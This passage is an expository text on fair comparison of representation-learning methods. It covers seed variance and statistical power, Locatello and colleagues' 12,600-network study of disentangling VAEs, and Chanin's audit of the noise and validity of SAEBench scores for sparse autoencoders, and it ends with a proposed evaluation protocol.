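Now suppose that someone repeats the comparison with the same data, architecture, width and tuning for both methods, and reports averages instead of the best runs. The true averages differ by 0.05, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.10 for each method. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, the number of runs per method must be about

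$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=2\times 7.85\times\Big(\frac{0.10}{0.05}\Big)^2\approx 63$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the true difference. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection (the power). If the standard deviation were only 0.05, 16 runs per method would be enough.

With one run each, the worse method would come out ahead 36% of the time. With five runs each, the test would detect the difference in only about 11% of comparisons. An observed difference has to reach about 0.15, three times the true value, to pass the test, so a small study that reports a significant improvement is likely to overstate it.

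### Twelve thousand models in one setup

Locatello and colleagues, who proved that independence alone cannot identify the factors, also measured how much the choice of method matters when the rest of the setup stays the same. They compared six methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and AnnealedVAE, which gradually increases how much information the latent layer may carry. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on seven data sets, 12,600 networks in total. Every network had the same convolutional encoder and decoder, the same optimiser, ten latent units and 300,000 training steps. They fixed all these choices in advance so that early results could not influence them.

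Four of the data sets were standard image collections: dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB. The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

Locatello and colleagues calculated six scores for each network. Two were the mutual information gap and Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a classifier can identify which factor the researchers held fixed from the latent values. Modularity measures whether each unit contains information about only one factor, and the SAP score compares the two units that best predict each factor.

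The methods' scores overlapped heavily. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in a score, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. Averaging the published figures over the six scores shows how much the data set matters:

| Data set | Explained by method | Explained by method and penalty strength |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% |
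| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |

The range is even wider for individual scores. The choice of method explained 1% of the variance in the BetaVAE score on Cars3D and 89% on Scream-dSprites. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on Scream-dSprites, so the 89% may partly reflect its failure rather than clear differences among all six methods.

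These percentages also depend on the penalty strengths that Locatello and colleagues chose. A wider range would probably have increased the share due to penalty strength and reduced the share due to the seed. No method was consistently the best across data sets and scores, even though each had 300 runs on every data set. A good run with a poor penalty strength often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength, so a paper with only a few runs of each method could have ranked them in almost any order.

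### Choosing settings without labels

All six scores require labels for the factors, but these methods are supposed to work without them. Researchers who choose a penalty strength by its disentanglement score are using information that the method's intended users don't have. Locatello and colleagues looked for other ways to choose, but quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, had no consistent relation to the scores. No single penalty strength worked best everywhere either.

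They then tested whether good settings carry over from one case to another. They picked the method and penalty strength with the highest score for one seed, and compared that choice with a randomly selected network under a different seed. This table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one:

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
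| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. Good settings therefore help with the data and score used to find them, but hardly at all when both change. In a 2020 extended version of the study, which added a data set and a seventh score, Locatello and colleagues report 81.9% when both stay the same and 52.7% when both change. Knowing that a setting is good also doesn't show which of its runs turned out well, because results vary so much between seeds.

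The drop from 80.7% to 62.6% on the same data shows that the scores measure different things. All except Modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly on the other data sets. The mutual information gap and Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score were among those that agreed most, yet they can still rank two networks in opposite orders. In the 2020 version, a FactorVAE trained on Shapes3D had a gap of 0.66 and a disentanglement score of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE-I had 0.33 and 0.94. Locatello and colleagues judged from the latent traversals that the two were about equally disentangled, with the DIP-VAE-I perhaps slightly better.

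A higher disentanglement score may also make no practical difference. Many researchers expected disentangled latent units to let a classifier learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent values, and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio can be misleading, since some AnnealedVAE networks did well on it only because their classifiers were poor even with 10,000 examples. The networks were also seldom well disentangled, so the result might change with better ones.

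Most of the study's images were synthetic, and their factors were few, discrete and independent. Locatello and colleagues did not vary the latent width, the optimiser or the number of layers, and they tested only convolutional networks. They note that some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths. The results date from 2019 and apply to unsupervised methods, not to the methods developed since that use labels or weak supervision.

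### Noise in the scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench is the standard collection of indirect scores for comparing SAEs. In his 2026 audit, Chanin tested six of these scores. Three of them appeared earlier in the comparison with random baselines: the interpretability of units' descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing. A fourth, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five data sets.

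The last two scores involve switching off latent units. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They switch off the units most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train a separate probe for each of several professions and switch off the units that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.

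Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed of the evaluation. The SAE had about 65,000 latent units and came from Google's published set for Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE never changed, any variation was noise in the score:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
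| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when researchers evaluate each of two SAEs once. It is about 3.9 times the standard deviation, which allows for the noise in both scores and for the uncertainty of estimating that noise from five runs. For TPP with 50 units, the difference between two SAEs would have to be almost as large as the score itself. Averaging five evaluations of each SAE reduces the multiple to about 1.5. (The paper states 1.0, but this does not follow from its own formula.)

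These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation. They can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but a different training seed might reverse the order. To compare methods, researchers also have to train several SAEs with each method, using different seeds.

### Scores that move the wrong way

Low noise doesn't help if a score measures the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs, two with the BatchTopK design and two with the Matryoshka design, on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, probing and interpretability all improved, but TPP with 50 or more units switched off got worse for all four SAEs. SCR with the standard ten units got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the whole run, which is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

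Longer training could conceivably make an SAE's features worse, but nothing else in the experiment suggests it did. If two papers use the same method, the one with the shorter training run could report a better result on either of these scores.

Chanin also tested three of the scores on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latent units each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He added a perfect reference, whose units had exactly the directions and values of the 4,096 most frequent features.

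At its standard setting, SCR gave the perfect reference a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its rank correlation with the recovery of true features was 0.65 with ten units switched off but −0.64 with 500, so at 500 the SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could recover. However, its scores leave little room to distinguish good SAEs. When the probe could use 16 units to detect a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

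Some scores also depend only on the SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each unit added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing, sae-probes and interpretability scores hardly changed, but the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

### When the seed picks the winner

Researchers more often need a benchmark to tell whether changing one setting helped than to tell apart two completely different designs. Chanin imitated the first case with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups the training used at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of the same evaluation separately.

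The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were causal editing and two versions of sae-probes. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so the winner in a single-seed comparison would have depended on the seed.

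Getting three different winners from three seeds is not strong evidence by itself that these scores cannot separate similar SAEs, because four equally good variants would produce that result 37.5% of the time. Chanin treats the count only as an illustration. The small share of variance due to the variant is better evidence. The variants may also be almost equally good, in which case no benchmark should show a clear winner.

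The scores were also less consistent with each other when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants, where sparse probing with one unit was negatively correlated with sparse probing with ten units.

Of the scores that go beyond reconstruction, sae-probes was the most reliable. It had little noise, improved steadily during training and separated the four different SAEs most clearly. Chanin attributes this to its larger number of tasks and to choosing the strength of the probes' penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate strength on data held out from training. Among the Matryoshka SAEs, however, the choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variance in the score, and with 16 units a different variant scored highest for each seed.

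The audit has the same kind of limits as the studies Chanin criticises. All his SAEs trained on real activations used one layer of one language model, and he trained each of the four designs with only one seed. The variants trained for 300 million tokens, which may have been too few. He could not test the interpretability score or causal editing on artificial activations, because both need real text. When he changed the artificial data, SCR's correlation with feature recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but he trained only five SAEs for each change. Passing the audit does not prove that a score measures the quality of an SAE on a real language model.

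Agreement with an established benchmark is weak support for a new one. Gulko and colleagues compared their score with SAEBench's interpretability score on 48 SAEs and found a rank correlation of 0.55. They then added the sparsity penalty and chose its weight to maximise agreement, which raised the correlation to 0.71. Since they tuned the weight on SAEBench's results, the higher figure does not independently confirm either benchmark.

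### A protocol for fair comparison

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing methods:

1. Use the same data, architecture, latent width and training length for every method.
2. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, and state whether the tuning used labels.
3. Choose settings with one group of seeds, then report the average and spread over new seeds.
4. Compare the methods at equal sparsity or equal reconstruction error, using whole curves instead of single points.
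5. Decide the number of runs in advance from the smallest difference that would matter.
6. Include a random reference and, where possible, a perfect one.
7. Report several scores, chosen before the results are known.

Rerunning a setting on new seeds removes the advantage of a lucky run. In the example of the two papers, every run came from a distribution with a mean of 0.60. The setting with the best of ten runs appears to score 0.75, but its expected score on new seeds is still 0.60.

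Comparing methods requires curves because a method usually trades one good quality for another. Suppose SAE design A explains 80% of the variance with 50 active units and 86% with 100, while design B explains 85% with 100. Comparing A at 50 with B at 100 makes B look better by five percentage points, but at 100 active units A is better by one. For VAEs, Locatello and colleagues warn against comparing methods at the same nominal penalty strength, because a strength of 10 has a different effect in each loss. Plotting the disentanglement score against the reconstruction error avoids this problem.

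Extra training runs usually reduce the uncertainty about a method's average score more than extra evaluations do. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 between training seeds and 0.03 between evaluations of the same network. Evaluating one network 100 times leaves an uncertainty of 0.10 about the method's average, while evaluating ten networks once each reduces it to 0.033.

A score is hard to interpret without reference points. In one of Chanin's tests, a trained SAE scored 0.858 on sparse probing, while an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity scored 0.744. If a perfect SAE could score 1, the trained one covered only 45% of the distance from random to perfect. Researchers can use a perfect SAE as a reference only when they know the true features, as in artificial data, but there the comparison can reveal a faulty metric, as it did for SCR.

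It helps to use several scores mainly because they can disagree. For example, the mutual information gap and the disentanglement score disagree when a network splits a factor between units, and averaging them would hide that disagreement.

### One setup can favour one method

Using the same setup for every method can still be unfair to some of them. Locatello and colleagues gave every method ten units on data with only a few factors. This may have put DIP-VAE-I at a disadvantage, because it can split a factor among spare units. They also used batches of 64 images for all methods, although the original papers used 400 for the DIP-VAEs and 2,048 for the β-TCVAE. They argue that only a common setup makes the comparison fair, and cite a test by Chen and colleagues in which smaller batches had little effect on the β-TCVAE.

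The alternative is to tune the whole setup separately for each method. This measures how well each method does at its best, instead of how well it does under given conditions. It also takes much more computing time. The original experiments took about 2.5 years on a single graphics processor. Testing every combination of three latent widths and three batch sizes would multiply this by nine, to almost 23 years. Giving each method the same computing time is not entirely fair either, because a method with three settings to tune needs more runs than a method with one.

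A compromise that takes less computation is to repeat the comparison in a few setups, including the one each method's developers recommend. If method B does better in all of them, the setup is unlikely to be the reason. If A does better with 10 latent units and B does better with 20, neither is better in general, and the useful finding is which method suits which width. Researchers can also report how the expected best score changes with the number of tuning runs, so that readers can look up the score for the number of runs they can do.

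### When setups cannot be matched

Sometimes nobody can repeat the experiments, because the data are private or training costs too much. Readers of the two imagined papers can then conclude that each method can reach its reported score in its own setup, at least in one run, but not that B is better than A. They can also rely on comparisons within each paper, if those were fair.

A baseline that appears in both papers helps a little. Suppose an ordinary β-VAE scored 0.55 in the first paper and 0.72 in the second. Method A then improved on it by 0.15 and method B by only 0.03, so A looks better even though its score of 0.70 is lower than B's 0.75. But this comparison assumes that an improvement on shapes would be about as large on cars, and there is reason to doubt that because settings transfer poorly between data sets. A score close to its upper limit also leaves less room for improvement.

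If the trained networks are public, researchers can score them all with the same code. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 networks, and Chanin released the SAEs from his training experiments. Rescoring removes differences in binning, predictors and evaluation noise, although differences in data and training remain. With the training code, researchers can also change one part of the setup at a time, as Saxe and colleagues did with the activation function in the dispute over compression.
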